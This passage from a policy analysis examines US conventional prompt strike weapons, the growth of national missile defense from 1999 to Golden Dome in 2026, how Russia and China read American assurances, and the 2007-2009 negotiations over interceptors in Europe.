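Command posts, radars and communications antennas are more realistic targets than missiles. There are fewer of them, many cannot move, and some are fragile enough for a few conventional warheads to wreck. Deeply buried command posts are harder to destroy, because a weapon designed to penetrate the ground has to slow down before it hits, which gives air defenses a better chance of stopping it. Striking command posts would leave the missiles intact, but it might delay the order to launch or make the retaliation less coordinated, which would help the interceptors.

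With the weapons of 2026, the United States could begin an attack on a large nuclear force using only conventional weapons, but it would still need nuclear warheads to destroy most of the silos. Its conventional weapons also could not reliably destroy missiles carried on trucks. Russian officials usually made their warning conditional, arguing that conventional weapons could threaten Russia's nuclear forces if the United States deployed large numbers of highly accurate ones.

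### The spear and the shield

Russia and China nevertheless took the program seriously, partly because they assumed the United States would use it together with missile defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials in both countries often said that the combination might let Washington attack their strategic forces without using its own nuclear weapons. Russia's military doctrine of December 2014 listed missile defense, the "global strike" concept and strategic non-nuclear precision weapons in a single entry among its external military dangers. The Russians also argued that such weapons might make an American attack more likely, since a president could order one without being the first to use nuclear weapons.

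In *Prompt Global Strike* (2014), Lora Saalman reported that Chinese technical journals also paired prompt strike with missile defense. Chinese writers called the combination *maodun*, the word for "contradiction," which joins the characters for spear and shield. They thought Washington wanted "absolute security," meaning the freedom to attack first and then stop any retaliation.

Neither weapon has to work perfectly in this two-stage attack. By the earlier GMD calculation, if a conventional strike had destroyed only half of the 20 missiles China had in 2001, American interceptors could have engaged all the rest, though there would still have been about an even chance that one got through.

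The Chinese writers worried most about how easily an American president might decide to use conventional weapons. Two researchers at a Beijing engineering institute argued that nuclear weapons had become "decorative" because nobody could use them, while the new conventional weapons were "easy to use and able to be used." A conventional strike on China would not break the taboo against nuclear use that has held since 1945. China has also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so if American conventional missiles began destroying its nuclear force, its leaders would have to choose between breaking that pledge and losing the force.

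Some of what these journals published was wrong. One expert at a military university incorrectly wrote that American hypersonic space weapons were "already deployed." Others treated the X-37B, a small unmanned spaceplane, as a strike weapon, or cited American programs that had ended decades before. Saalman noted that the writers often overestimated American progress. Most were engineers and military researchers, some of whom worked on similar weapons and had an interest in describing the American ones as formidable. Their articles are good evidence of what China's weapons institutes thought, but weaker evidence of its leaders' views.

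The same two Beijing researchers refused to treat a canceled American program as finished, and that judgment has held up better. After the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle-2 failed twice, they noted that the Pentagon planned no third flight but wrote that "abandonment is unlikely." The program did end, and nobody built a global-range glider. But the Air Force's ARRW, which went into production in October 2026, carries a glider derived from that work. The researchers were right that failed tests did not mean Washington had lost interest, though ARRW's much shorter range means they were wrong if they expected a weapon that could reach anywhere on Earth.

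### How another country could misread a launch

The members of Congress who blocked the Trident plan worried instead that Russia might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one and retaliate, even if the United States had no intention of attacking Russia. The United States has traditionally aimed its ballistic missiles over the North Pole, and many of the likely targets lay south of Russia and China. A missile on its way to one of them could seem for several minutes to be heading for Russian or Chinese territory.

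The Air Force and Navy proposed ways to distinguish conventional missiles from nuclear ones. The conventional missiles could be kept at bases without nuclear weapons, use a new type of rocket, and fly a lower path, peaking at only about 150 kilometers. The United States could also warn Russia of a launch over a hotline or let Russian inspectors look at the missiles. But CPGS was meant for sudden attacks at the start of an unexpected conflict, when there might be no time to warn anyone. Inspectors also could not rule out that someone had changed the warheads since their last visit.

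The National Institute for Public Policy, a research group that favored building the weapons, thought the danger was exaggerated. Its report, *Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (Scheber, Schneider and colleagues, 2012), argued that Russia had repaired its early-warning system since the 1990s and would have little difficulty telling a CPGS launch from a nuclear one. In the report's view, if Russia was unsure, it would probably wait, as it had during earlier false alarms. Russian politicians had suggested that Russia might respond with nuclear weapons, but Russian officers had contradicted them. The report concluded that the politicians were trying to stop the American program.

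The National Academy of Sciences had also judged the risk of a mistaken nuclear response to be very low. Russia had watched hundreds of American missile launches and could work out where a ballistic missile was going. In 2008 no other nuclear-armed state could detect and track American launches, so China could hardly have mistaken one for a nuclear attack.

Acton agreed that Washington had paid too much attention to this problem, which he called warhead ambiguity, but only because he thought other dangers were worse, including destination ambiguity, or not knowing where a weapon is going. Officials had chosen gliders partly because their unusual path would distinguish them from nuclear missiles. But a glider can turn, and radars lose sight of it after the rocket burns out. A country that saw the launch might know that the weapon was not an ordinary nuclear missile and still not know whether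 it was the target. Choosing gliders to reduce warhead ambiguity had therefore made destination ambiguity worse. This weakens the institute's claim that Russia could easily tell what was happening, at least for the type of weapon the United States went on to build.

Acton also warned of a danger he called target ambiguity. China reportedly used one command system for both its nuclear missiles and the conventional missiles it would fire at American aircraft carriers. If the United States struck that system to protect its ships, Beijing might conclude that Washington was trying to disable its nuclear force. Better radars would not help, because China would already know which weapon had been used and where it had hit, but not why. Fear of such an attack could also push either side to strike first. China might attack the GPS satellites that guide American weapons, and the United States might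 try to destroy China's anti-satellite weapons before China could use them.

The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest because they focus on different risks. Scheber and colleagues mainly asked whether Russia would fire nuclear weapons by mistake, and they made a good case that it would not. Acton was more concerned with how a war with China might escalate, and his argument is stronger on that question. He also thought that conventional prompt strike weapons would probably strengthen deterrence, partly because an adversary would fear the same unpredictable escalation.

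Scheber and colleagues also disagreed with many critics about an arms race. They argued that Russia and China wanted long-range precision missiles for their own military reasons and would have built them anyway. Russia did begin work on its nuclear-armed Avangard glider in the 1980s, long before CPGS. The American influence is easier to see in China. Saalman found thousands of Chinese articles on gliders and hypersonic flight, and nearly all the studies of China's own designs that she examined referred to American programs as models. China tested its own hypersonic glider in January 2014. This evidence suggests that the Chinese and American efforts were connected, though it does not prove that China would have built nothing without the American example.

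### What New START counted

The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, in April 2010. Russia had initially wanted it to ban conventional warheads on strategic missiles. The American negotiators refused because a ban would have interfered with CPGS. But they agreed to count conventional warheads on such missiles toward the treaty's limits as if they were nuclear, because inspectors would have found it almost impossible to tell the two apart. In the preamble, the two governments described themselves as "mindful of the impact" of conventionally armed strategic missiles on stability.

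The counting rule gave Russia a better reason than Gates's word to believe that the number of conventional Trident missiles would stay small. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and every conventional warhead on a Trident would have taken the place of a nuclear one. The 96 that the Navy once wanted would have used up about 6% of the total. That reduction in nuclear warheads would have been trivial for a few missiles but large for hundreds.

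But the rule applied only to missiles that followed a ballistic path for most of their flight. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that boost-glide weapons would not count because they did not follow such a path. Russia could raise the matter in the commission the two countries had set up to handle disputes, but the United States could deploy the weapons without waiting for an answer or for Russia's agreement. Scheber and colleagues saw this as an opportunity, and noted that the treaty permitted many types of CPGS, both inside and outside its limits.

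Congress had already refused to fund the converted Tridents that New START would have counted. The treaty's limits did not cover the gliders the Pentagon went on to develop, or the shorter-range missiles and bomber-launched weapons that followed. China was not a party to the treaty and had no right even to raise the question. The treaty allowed a single five-year extension, which ran out in February 2026, nine months before Lozano announced that Dark Eagle was ready.

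## How a limited defense lost its limits

While it lasted, New START legally limited American nuclear warheads but not American interceptors. In 1999, US law called for a defense against a "limited" attack. By the end of 2025, GMD still had 44 interceptors, but the law called for a "next-generation missile defense shield," and President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to plan for attacks by "peer" powers, which in practice means Russia and China.

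### Why rivals looked past the number of interceptors

A missile defense needs sensors to track incoming missiles, a command network to turn the tracks into aiming instructions, and interceptors. The sensors and the network take the longest to build, and the best site for a large radar may be in another country. Once they are working, their owner can enlarge the defense by digging silos and buying interceptors, at least until there are more objects in the sky than the radars can follow. The ABM Treaty restricted radars to prevent this kind of breakout.

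Soon after leaving the treaty, the United States started work on the radar network, the slow part of a missile defense to build. The White House's *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002), a presidential directive that *The Washington Times* later obtained, set out Bush's plan to ask Britain and Denmark for permission to upgrade early-warning radars at Fylingdales in England and Thule in Greenland. By 2010 the Obama administration could plan around a worldwide system of radars and communications that "mostly already exist," according to the Arms Control Association's *A Flawed and Dangerous U.S. Missile Defense Plan*. The same article put the price of a Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) interceptor at roughly $70 million.

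The table uses that price to estimate roughly what breakout would cost. It assumes, as before, that the defender already has 44 interceptors and fires four at each warhead.

| Warheads to engage | Interceptors needed | Additional interceptors | Cost of the additional interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (China's whole force in 2001) | 80 | 36 | $2.5 billion |
| 112 (China's mobile ICBMs, with one warhead each) | 448 | 404 | $28 billion |
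| 150 (Russia after a first strike) | 600 | 556 | $39 billion |

The estimate leaves out silos, crews and any new radars, and the interceptors might still go after decoys instead of warheads. But the first sum is small by Pentagon standards, and the government could afford even the third by spreading it over a decade.

In practice GMD grew slowly, and anyone in Moscow or Beijing who predicted a rush of new interceptors after 2004 would have been wrong for more than twenty years. The Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense* counted eight interceptors in Alaska and California at the end of 2004. By 2022 there were 44, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's Missile Defense Review lacks execution plan, analysts say*. Trump announced 20 more in 2019, and the Biden administration planned the same number in 2022, but their replacement design is still in development.

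The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) noted that Russia and China had nonetheless rejected the American argument that GMD was no threat to them for more than two decades, arguing that the United States might later expand it. A missile that Chinese engineers began designing in 2002 might still have to get past American defenses in 2030, and they could not predict those defenses well from the number of silos in Alaska in 2004. American laws, policy reviews and speeches were better evidence of where the program was going, and most of them were public.

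### What the documents of 1999 and 2002 left open

In the 1999 Act, Congress wrote that the "limited" attack might be "accidental, unauthorized, or deliberate," but these words received less attention than "limited." North Korea and Iran did not yet have missiles that could reach the continental United States, so an accidental or unauthorized launch would most likely have come from Russia or China. The law therefore covered a small Russian or Chinese attack from the beginning, if neither government had ordered it.

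In January 2002 Rumsfeld said he wanted to intercept missiles in every phase of flight and defend "against all ranges of threats," as the Arms Control Association reported. He probably meant missiles of every range, but a suspicious reader could take him to mean missiles from every country.

Bush signed the directive on December 16, 2002. It ruled out "a final, fixed missile defense architecture." The first interceptors would be a "starting point," and the number and location of the systems would "change over time." Possible additions included more interceptors on land and at sea, an airborne laser, and the development and testing of defenses in space. Bush also dismissed the distinction between theater and national defenses as "outmoded," although the ABM Treaty had depended on it. He correctly described all this as "fully consistent" with the 1999 Act, which put no limit on the defense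 itself.

The administration was open about all of this. In his *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative* (Bush, 2002), issued the day after he signed the directive, Bush called the first capabilities "modest" and promised "improved and expanded capabilities later." In May 2003 the White House published most of the directive as its *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense Fact Sheet* (2003).

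Comparing the internal directive with the published version gives modest evidence that Bush meant what he told Russia and China. The published version referred to "some states" pursuing long-range missiles, and the internal one gave North Korea as the example. Both called Russia a new friend, and neither mentioned China. If his government had privately wanted a shield against Russia or China, the internal version might have shown some sign of it.

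The public version also omitted a sentence in which Bush ordered progress on a "new triad" that combined long-range conventional and nuclear strike weapons with missile defenses. Russian and Chinese strategists feared exactly this combination. The omission probably concealed little, since the administration's 2001 Nuclear Posture Review had already covered both the strike weapons and the defenses. But it suggests that officials preferred to present missile defense to the public without mentioning the strike weapons.

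### Deterrence for Russia and China, interceptors for North Korea

The official American answer to Russia and China hardly changed from 2010 to 2022. As CSIS's *The 2022 Missile Defense Review* pointed out, the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all wrote in their policy reviews that the United States would rely on strategic deterrence against large intercontinental attacks and use interceptors against smaller threats.

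Admiral James Winnefeld, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained why in May 2014. He said that defending against Russia's deterrent would be "too hard and too expensive and too strategically destabilizing to even try" (quoted in Reif, *Congress Rewrites Missile Defense Policy*, 2017). This was about as clear a statement as any American officer made, but two of his three reasons, difficulty and cost, would weaken if the technology improved. Only the third concerned how Russia might react.

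In 2016 Representative Trent Franks and Senator Ted Cruz got the word "limited" removed from their chambers' versions of the annual defense bill. Franks argued that China and Russia were developing missiles, including hypersonic weapons, designed to exploit American weaknesses. Representative Mike Rogers added that the 1999 law dated from a time when "Russia was a peaceful partner." The final act set the goal of "an effective, robust layered missile defense system" against a "developing and increasingly complex" threat. Another provision encouraged research on defenses in space, although the head of the Missile Defense Agency had told Congress that he had serious doubts about whether interceptors there would work or be affordable.

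The Obama White House had strongly objected to removing the word "limited," which it said showed that the system was meant for Iran and North Korea and not for "the strategic deterrence forces of Russia and China." Obama signed the bill anyway on December 23, 2016, because the new wording was one provision in a law that governed the whole defense budget. According to the U.S. Congress, the only policy left in the 1999 Act is to seek negotiated reductions in Russian nuclear forces.

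Two American missile defense specialists thought the change mattered less than the White House feared. Thomas Karako, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reif that dropping "limited" did not mean "unlimited." Kenneth Todorov, a retired general and former deputy director of the Missile Defense Agency, said he had never felt the word "constrained us in any way," even in work on the most serious missile threats. He considered the change unnecessary and thought Russia and China might cite it as proof that the defenses were aimed at them.

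Todorov's remark supports the Chinese scholars who told Tompkins in 2002 that the assurance was only a declared policy. If the word "limited" never constrained the agency, it gave Russia and China little protection while it was in the law. They could still learn something when Congress removed it over the president's objection. In the earlier calculation, a rival learned little from hearing the assurance but would have learned a great deal from not hearing it.

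In the next review, released in January 2019, the Trump administration wrote that the United States "relies on deterrence" against large and sophisticated Russian and Chinese attacks, as quoted in The Diplomat's *After US Missile Defense Salvo Test Against ICBM, China Warns of Proceeding*. Trump presented the review very differently at the Pentagon. In the White House's *Remarks by President Trump and Vice President Pence Announcing Missile Defense Review*, he said the goal was to destroy any missile launched against the United States, "anywhere, anytime, anyplace," and complained of "self-imposed limits." He wanted a program that could "shield every city in the United States" and promised never to negotiate away the right to build it. He also spoke of stopping attacks "before or after launch" and said a space-based layer would be a big part of American defense "and, obviously, of our offense."

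Two months later John Bolton, the national security adviser, said in a radio interview that China's nuclear build-up was "one of the reasons" the administration wanted to strengthen national missile defense. That made it harder for even a charitable listener in Beijing to put Trump's remarks down to his way of speaking and trust the written review.

Congress then moved in the opposite direction. In December 2019 it set a national policy of relying on nuclear deterrence against "near-peer intercontinental missile threats" and improving defenses against "rogue states," as the Heritage Foundation recounts. For the first time, American law, and not just a review, distinguished between the two kinds of adversary. By December 2024 Congress had dropped the reference to rogue states, but the U.S. Code's *National missile defense policy* still contained the sentence on near-peers.

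### The SM-3 test of 2020

Meanwhile the United States found a possible second source of interceptors. The 2019 review called for testing the newest SM-3 against an intercontinental missile in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Seeks Missile Defense Buildup*. The interceptor destroyed its target in a test that November.

The test showed why the ABM Treaty had banned testing theater weapons against strategic missiles. A single success under favorable conditions did not make the Navy's ships a national defense, since a ship has to be in the right part of the ocean to help. But a Chinese planner who could reasonably count only the 44 interceptors in silos before the test now also had to decide how many of the SM-3s on American ships to include. That number depended on where the Navy sent its ships in a crisis and how well it had connected them to other radars, so nobody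 in Beijing could observe it.

The Biden administration's 2022 review restored a consistent message. It kept deterrence as the answer to China and Russia and planned 20 Next Generation Interceptors, according to the Department of Defense's *Missile Defense Review (MDR) Fact Sheet* (2022). These would have brought GMD to 64 interceptors, raising the number of warheads it could engage at four shots each from 11 to 16. That was still far too few to threaten Russia's deterrent. A larger Chinese force could also absorb the increase, though with less to spare after a first strike.

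### The order of January 2025

Trump gave up the distinction between large and small adversaries a week into his second term. In an executive order of January 27, 2025, he told the Pentagon to plan a shield against missiles of all kinds "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" and made it policy to defend the country against "any foreign aerial attack" (Federal Register, 2025).

Three of the order's other instructions were at least as important to a rival worried about its ability to retaliate. First, Trump asked for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch." That could mean striking missiles on the ground, which would make offensive weapons part of the missile defense plan.

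Second, Trump asked for defenses against a "countervalue attack," meaning an attack on cities and other civilian targets, and for a list of places to protect if "nuclear adversaries" launched one. A state that strikes first to disarm its enemy aims mostly at missiles and command posts, while a state that has already lost most of its weapons is more likely to threaten cities. Trump was therefore asking for protection against the kind of attack Russia or China would probably make in retaliation. Any government would want to protect its cities first, but Jervis had classed this kind of defense as offensive.

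Third, Trump made it policy to "guarantee" America's second-strike capability. He evidently considered that capability essential to American security, but he made no such commitment about any other country's.

Congress put much of the order into law in the defense act that Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The act removed the sentence about relying on nuclear deterrence against near-peer missiles. That sentence had been law for almost six years, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, described it as an assurance meant to address concerns in Beijing and Moscow. The new text, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *National Missile Defense Policy* (2026), calls for defending the country against "increasingly complex ballistic, hypersonic glide, and cruise missiles" and does not distinguish large powers from small ones. Congress also demanded quarterly briefings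 and an annual report because the defense committees were unsure the program would work.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome, the program that came out of the order, is so far much smaller than its stated aims. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the dispute over its cost. In March 2026, General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer in charge, said the program would cost $185 billion over ten years. In May, the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, estimated that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

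The two figures cover different periods, but that explains only part of the gap, since the first works out to $60 billion a year and the second to $18.5 billion. Guetlein says outside estimators do not understand the design. The budget office has had little chance to learn about it because the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings. Both figures could be roughly right if Guetlein is not planning to build everything the president ordered.

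Guetlein's speech of September 17, 2026 suggests that he is not, at least for now. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack." A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, is supposed to add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons. Trump had wanted the whole system finished by the end of 2029.

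The first stage is closer to the limited defense of 1999 than to the order of 2025, but it would not clearly exclude Russian or Chinese missiles. Both countries have submarines that could fire a few missiles at Washington with little warning, so a decapitation attack is more plausible from them than from North Korea. A defense that could stop a few Russian or Chinese missiles fired in a surprise attack might also stop a few fired in retaliation. Guetlein's statement should therefore reassure Russia more than China, because Russia would expect to have many more warheads left to retaliate with.

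Space-based interceptors are the part of the program with the most room to grow. The Space Force is developing them through a prize contest with four milestones. Twelve contractors passed the first milestone in the summer of 2026 with ground tests of components, such as propulsion and the data links between sensors and interceptors. For the second, starting in 2027, they have to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first team to do so will get another $40 million. The Space Force expects to award $3.2 billion in prizes in total, and will order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office decides one is feasible.

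Congress provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors in July 2025, as part of $24 billion in extra money for missile defense. The regular request for fiscal 2026 was another $43 billion, more than the 556 GMD interceptors in the breakout estimate would cost. Trump asked for another $18 billion for Golden Dome in 2027 through a separate party-line bill, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that this money was unlikely to be approved.

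Launching thousands of satellites used to be one of the slow parts of building a defense in space. Stein and colleagues compare the program to Brilliant Pebbles, a very similar American plan from about 35 years ago that called for more launches than anyone could afford. Commercial rockets have since become far cheaper, and Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, has more than 10,000 satellites. Stein and colleagues still think the interceptors are a poor choice, because they would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars and Russia and China could easily counter them. But a Chinese planner can no longer assume that the United States couldn't launch the interceptors.

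### How Moscow and Beijing read it

Russia and China responded in a joint statement on May 8, 2025, during Xi Jinping's visit to Moscow. *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren, 2025), a study for a US Air Force research institute, quotes the statement. The two countries objected to a defense "not subject to any constraints" that would cover missiles from peer opponents, and said it would seriously endanger strategic stability. They were particularly concerned about American plans to stop missiles before launch.

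Guo Xiaobing, who directs an arms control center at a state-affiliated institute in Beijing, noted that American missile defense was once aimed at rogue states but was now aimed at other major powers. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said China was "seriously concerned," and a defense ministry spokesman compared the program to opening Pandora's box.

An article on the state-run site China.com asked whether Golden Dome was a real threat or a paper tiger. It cited the American Physical Society's estimate that stopping ten solid-fueled missiles would take 16,000 interceptors in space. It also cited a former American space official who thought 273 interceptors could be ready within months and would succeed 96% of the time. The article concluded that the program was dangerous either way, because a working system would undermine other countries' deterrents, and building one that didn't work would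 still show a recklessness that made war more likely. Since this argument leaves no version of the program that China could accept, it is weak evidence of what Beijing fears.

Van Oudenaren observes that Chinese officials also did not acknowledge any part in the problem, either through China's rapid nuclear expansion or through its reluctance to join arms control talks with Washington and Moscow. The joint statement did not mention the space weapons that Russia and China are developing. One Chinese newspaper, *China Youth Daily*, did suggest that Russian progress on hypersonic missiles may have helped motivate Golden Dome.

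Moscow's criticism has since focused on space. At the United Nations in October 2026, Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry said Golden Dome would soon put weapons in orbit and was evidence of aggressive American intentions, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026). If he meant a working defense, "soon" is an exaggeration, because the contractors' first flight tests are not due until 2027.

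Guetlein's smaller first stage may not change these views much. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that rivals will respond to the program's ambition and budget even if the defense never works. They expect rivals to develop more warheads, weapons that go around the defense, and ways to attack it.

### Whether the policy changed because the threat did

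Supporters of a larger defense say that critics have the order of events backwards, because Russia and China enlarged and modernized their forces even though the United States kept its defenses small for two decades. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) called for stronger national defenses in response to China's rise as a nuclear near-peer. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of the new defense act, *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*, also cited "rapidly expanding Chinese and Russian nuclear arsenals."

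Costlow and Soofer (2023), in *US Homeland Missile Defense*, add that the military strategies of China, Russia and North Korea rely heavily on missiles for coercion. This makes the case for defenses stronger than it would be if the only danger were an all-out attack. A defense that could stop two or three missiles might make it less attractive for a country to fire that many to frighten the United States out of a war, even if the defense could do nothing about 300.

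The supporters have good evidence for the changes since 2016. Franks and Rogers cited Russian and Chinese weapons as their reason at the time, as did Bolton in 2019 and Trump in 2025. The argument is weaker for 2002. Bush ruled out a fixed architecture and listed space-based defenses as a possibility while he was calling Russia a friend and China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. The growth of Russian and Chinese forces can explain why later presidents and Congress used the freedom Bush had kept, but not why he kept it.

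The two sides also disagree about what prompted the development of the weapons Franks cited. Lamb and Grego say the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to develop missiles that could evade defenses, and Putin said much the same in 2018. If they are even partly right, the United States was responding in 2016 to weapons that its own decision in 2002 had encouraged. McNamara described this pattern in 1967, and it can occur without either government lying.

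Even if the threat fully justified the change, an assurance that lapses once a country builds more weapons does little to reassure a country that expects to build them. In 2001 American officials could have told Beijing how much growth in its arsenal would lead Washington to reconsider. Instead they called China's modernization "unnecessary" and did not state the condition.

### False promises, or promises that could not last

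There is little evidence that the early assurances were lies. For more than twenty years the United States built a system too small to matter much to Russia, and the internal directive of 2002 cited the threat from North Korea. Trump wrote in his order that official policy since 2002 had been "only to stay ahead of rogue-nation threats" and accidental or unauthorized launches. He was criticizing his predecessors' restraint, so he had no reason to exaggerate it.

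A listener could also fairly call Bush's assurances misleading, because he gave them while deliberately keeping open every option that would worry Russia and China. But he kept those options open in public, and said the day after signing the directive that the first interceptors were only a beginning. Anyone who compared his assurances with his plans could see that the assurances described what the United States intended at the time and did not settle what it would do later.

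Some invented numbers show how little sincerity helps over a long period. Suppose every president means the assurance when giving it, but each new presidential term brings a 10% chance that the administration will abandon it. Six terms began between 2005 and 2025. The chance that at least one of those administrations would abandon it is

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

Even a Chinese planner who completely believed Bush in 2002 would have had to give the promise close to an even chance of lasting the life of a new missile. Good relations might have lowered the 10% risk, and a growing Chinese arsenal probably raised it.

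The planner would have been right to expect the policy to change, but would have expected the weapons too early, since no American president has yet fielded a defense that could stop a large Chinese attack. A future president and Congress could restore the sentence on near-peers as easily as their predecessors removed it. Russia and China would then have the old assurance back, but the United States would still have the upgraded radars and would already have shown that an SM-3 could hit an intercontinental-range missile.

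## Attempts to make the assurances believable

American officials knew that Russia and China doubted the assurances, and from 2007 on they tried to make them more convincing by offering technical briefings, visits to missile sites, shared data and a delay in switching a system on. They also dropped two planned weapons that worried Moscow. But they refused to let another government limit the number, speed or location of US interceptors. Washington's stated policy, which Thränert (2015) quoted, was to "continue to reject any negotiated restraints on US ballistic missile defenses."

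### Ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in Azerbaijan

In early 2007 the Bush administration opened formal talks with Poland and the Czech Republic. It wanted to put ten interceptors in Poland (modified versions of the ones in Alaska) and an X-band radar in the Czech Republic. X-band radars use short wavelengths and can track an object precisely enough to guide an interceptor to it. American intelligence agencies thought Iran might have long-range missiles before 2015, and Washington said the two sites would defend against those.

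Putin made Bush a counter-offer at the G8 summit in Germany that June. Russia was leasing a large Soviet-built radar at Gabala, in Azerbaijan, that covered Iran, and he proposed sending its data to the United States in real time. In return, the United States would give up both European sites and put its interceptors in Turkey, in Iraq or on ships. The governments involved would jointly assess missile threats up to 2020 and share command of the system equally, and none would act unilaterally during the talks. The Acronym Institute's *President Putin on Russia's missile defence offer* (2007) reprints the press conference where he gave the details of the offer.

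The offer would have restricted where the interceptors stood, which was Russia's main complaint. Interceptors in Turkey would be much farther than those in Poland from the paths of Russian missiles flying north toward the United States. Putin also argued that Washington had time to wait, because Iran's missiles had a range of 1,400 kilometers, both countries would see any test of a longer-range one, and four or five years normally pass between a first test and deployment. That was a fair point, but waiting would have left little margin, since the Pentagon hoped to have its first Polish interceptor in place in 2011, four years after the talks began.

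The Arms Control Association noted that the interceptors Putin had in mind would differ technically from the ten planned for Poland. They would probably have protected Europe better than they protected the United States. An American general inspected the Gabala radar in September, and a spokesman for the Missile Defense Agency said it "cannot replace an X-band radar," according to Arms Control Today's *No Progress on Missile Defense, Nukes*. It could be useful for helping to aim the Czech radar, but Russia did not support using it that way.

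Putin had already improved the offer in July, at the Bush family home in Maine, by proposing a new radar in southern Russia. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Bush called the idea "innovative" but said the Czech Republic and Poland still had to be "an integral part of the system." Russia was offering its data in place of the two sites, but the United States wanted the data and the sites.

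Bush had some reason to suspect that Putin made the offer just to stop a project he disliked, since the radar already existed and offering it required little of Russia. But a government opposed to every American defense is unlikely to have suggested putting interceptors in Turkey or on warships. Putin said that interceptors on ships would not destabilize Europe, though Russia later objected to American plans to deploy them that way.

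### The American counter-offers

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Defense Secretary Robert Gates made two proposals in Moscow in October 2007. The first was that Russian observers might visit the sites. The second, as Gates described it in Miles's *Missile Defense Dominates Gates Meetings in Czech Republic*, was that the United States might build the system but "perhaps delay activating" it until there was concrete proof of an Iranian threat. The AP reported that on the day Gates described this in Prague, Bush said in Washington that the danger from Iran required serious attention "now," so a Russian official could reasonably have wondered how long the delay would last.

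The written version reached Moscow in November, and Sergey Lavrov, by then foreign minister, called it "a serious rollback" from what Russia had heard in October. An American official replied that the Russians had "overly interpreted" the earlier remarks. Arms Control Today's *Europe Anti-Missile Plan Faces Hard Sell* reports both statements.

| Subject | What Lavrov said Russia had heard in October | What American officials said they had offered |
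|---|---|---|
| Timing | No interceptors in the silos and no radar operation until a threat appeared | A finished system, with activation possibly delayed until there was clear evidence |
| Access | A permanent Russian presence at both sites | Visits or a presence, if the Czech and Polish governments agreed |
| Decision to activate | Russian input | Talks about each side's criteria, with no need for Russian consent |

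The difference over timing mattered because an observer can confirm that a silo is empty, and the owner needs time to fill it. Empty silos would therefore have limited the system for as long as they stayed empty. A complete system that needed only an order could have started operating much sooner, and Russia would have had to rely on Washington's word that the order depended on Iran.

The Americans had good reasons for holding back. No president was likely to give Russia a veto over a defense of the United States and its allies. Moscow's troops had left the two host countries, Poland and the Czech Republic, only in the early 1990s. Gates promised the Czechs that nothing would happen without their consent, so Washington could not promise Russia access on its own authority.

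Bush and Putin discussed the problem again at Sochi in April 2008. According to American staff notes of the meeting, the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2008), Putin asked to see what was going on at the sites "every day and every moment." He wanted to know whether Russian experts would have full access or would sit in an embassy and ask permission to visit. Bush said the system could not intercept more than one or two missiles, but acknowledged to Putin, "You won't be comfortable until we can prove it to you."

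Bush raised the commitment problem himself. He was "worried about the next ones who will come to power" and hoped a written framework would oblige a future American president to work with Russia. Chinese scholars had seen the same weakness in his assurances six years earlier. But the document the two presidents issued bound no one. In the text released by the White House (2008), Russia still opposed the sites, though it said the American measures, "if agreed and implemented," would be useful in "assuaging" its concerns. Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, told reporters in a White House briefing that the wording had been settled only that day.

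Hadley said monitors could see that the radar was "focused south, instead of east or north," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putin sees dispute, Bush a 'breakthrough'*. Continuous monitoring would have helped Russia by showing if the radar turned, but it would not have stopped the United States from turning it or adding interceptors.

The monitoring plan never became an agreement. The United States signed the radar agreement with the Czech government in July 2008 and a separate one with Poland in August, about a week after Russia's short war with Georgia, when US-Russian relations were at their worst in years. The Czech parliament had not ratified the radar agreement when the next American president withdrew the deployment plan.

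### Obama's replacement plan

In September 2009 President Obama canceled the ten interceptors and the Czech radar. He replaced them with a plan to deploy SM-3 interceptors in four phases. The first phase, in 2011, put SM-3s on ships in the Mediterranean. Land sites in Romania and Poland would follow in 2015 and 2018, with improved versions of the missile. A faster version, the SM-3 IIB, would arrive around 2020 and have some ability to stop intercontinental missiles.

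The cancellation met Russia's complaint directly in one respect, because it removed the interceptors that could have reached Russian ICBMs. The first phase also looked much like Putin's 2007 proposal, with interceptors on ships and, from the end of 2011, a radar in Turkey. Zhao (2020), in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, says Washington made the cancellation partly to address Russian concerns.

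Obama instead justified the decision by saying that Iran's shorter-range missiles were advancing faster than expected and that the SM-3 was a proven defense against them. He said in a television interview that it would be a bonus if the decision made the Russians less "paranoid". Republicans accused him of abandoning Poland to please Moscow, so the decision did him some political harm at home. It was still a weak signal to Russia, because a president with no interest in reassuring Russia could have made the same choice for the reasons Obama gave.

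The fourth phase then revived the old problem because its interceptor, the SM-3 IIB, had no final design. Nobody could show that it would stay below 5.5 kilometers per second, the speed at which an interceptor in Poland might reach a Russian missile. Moscow had got rid of ten fast interceptors but now faced an unknown number of new ones at the end of the decade.

### Lisbon and the demand for a legal guarantee

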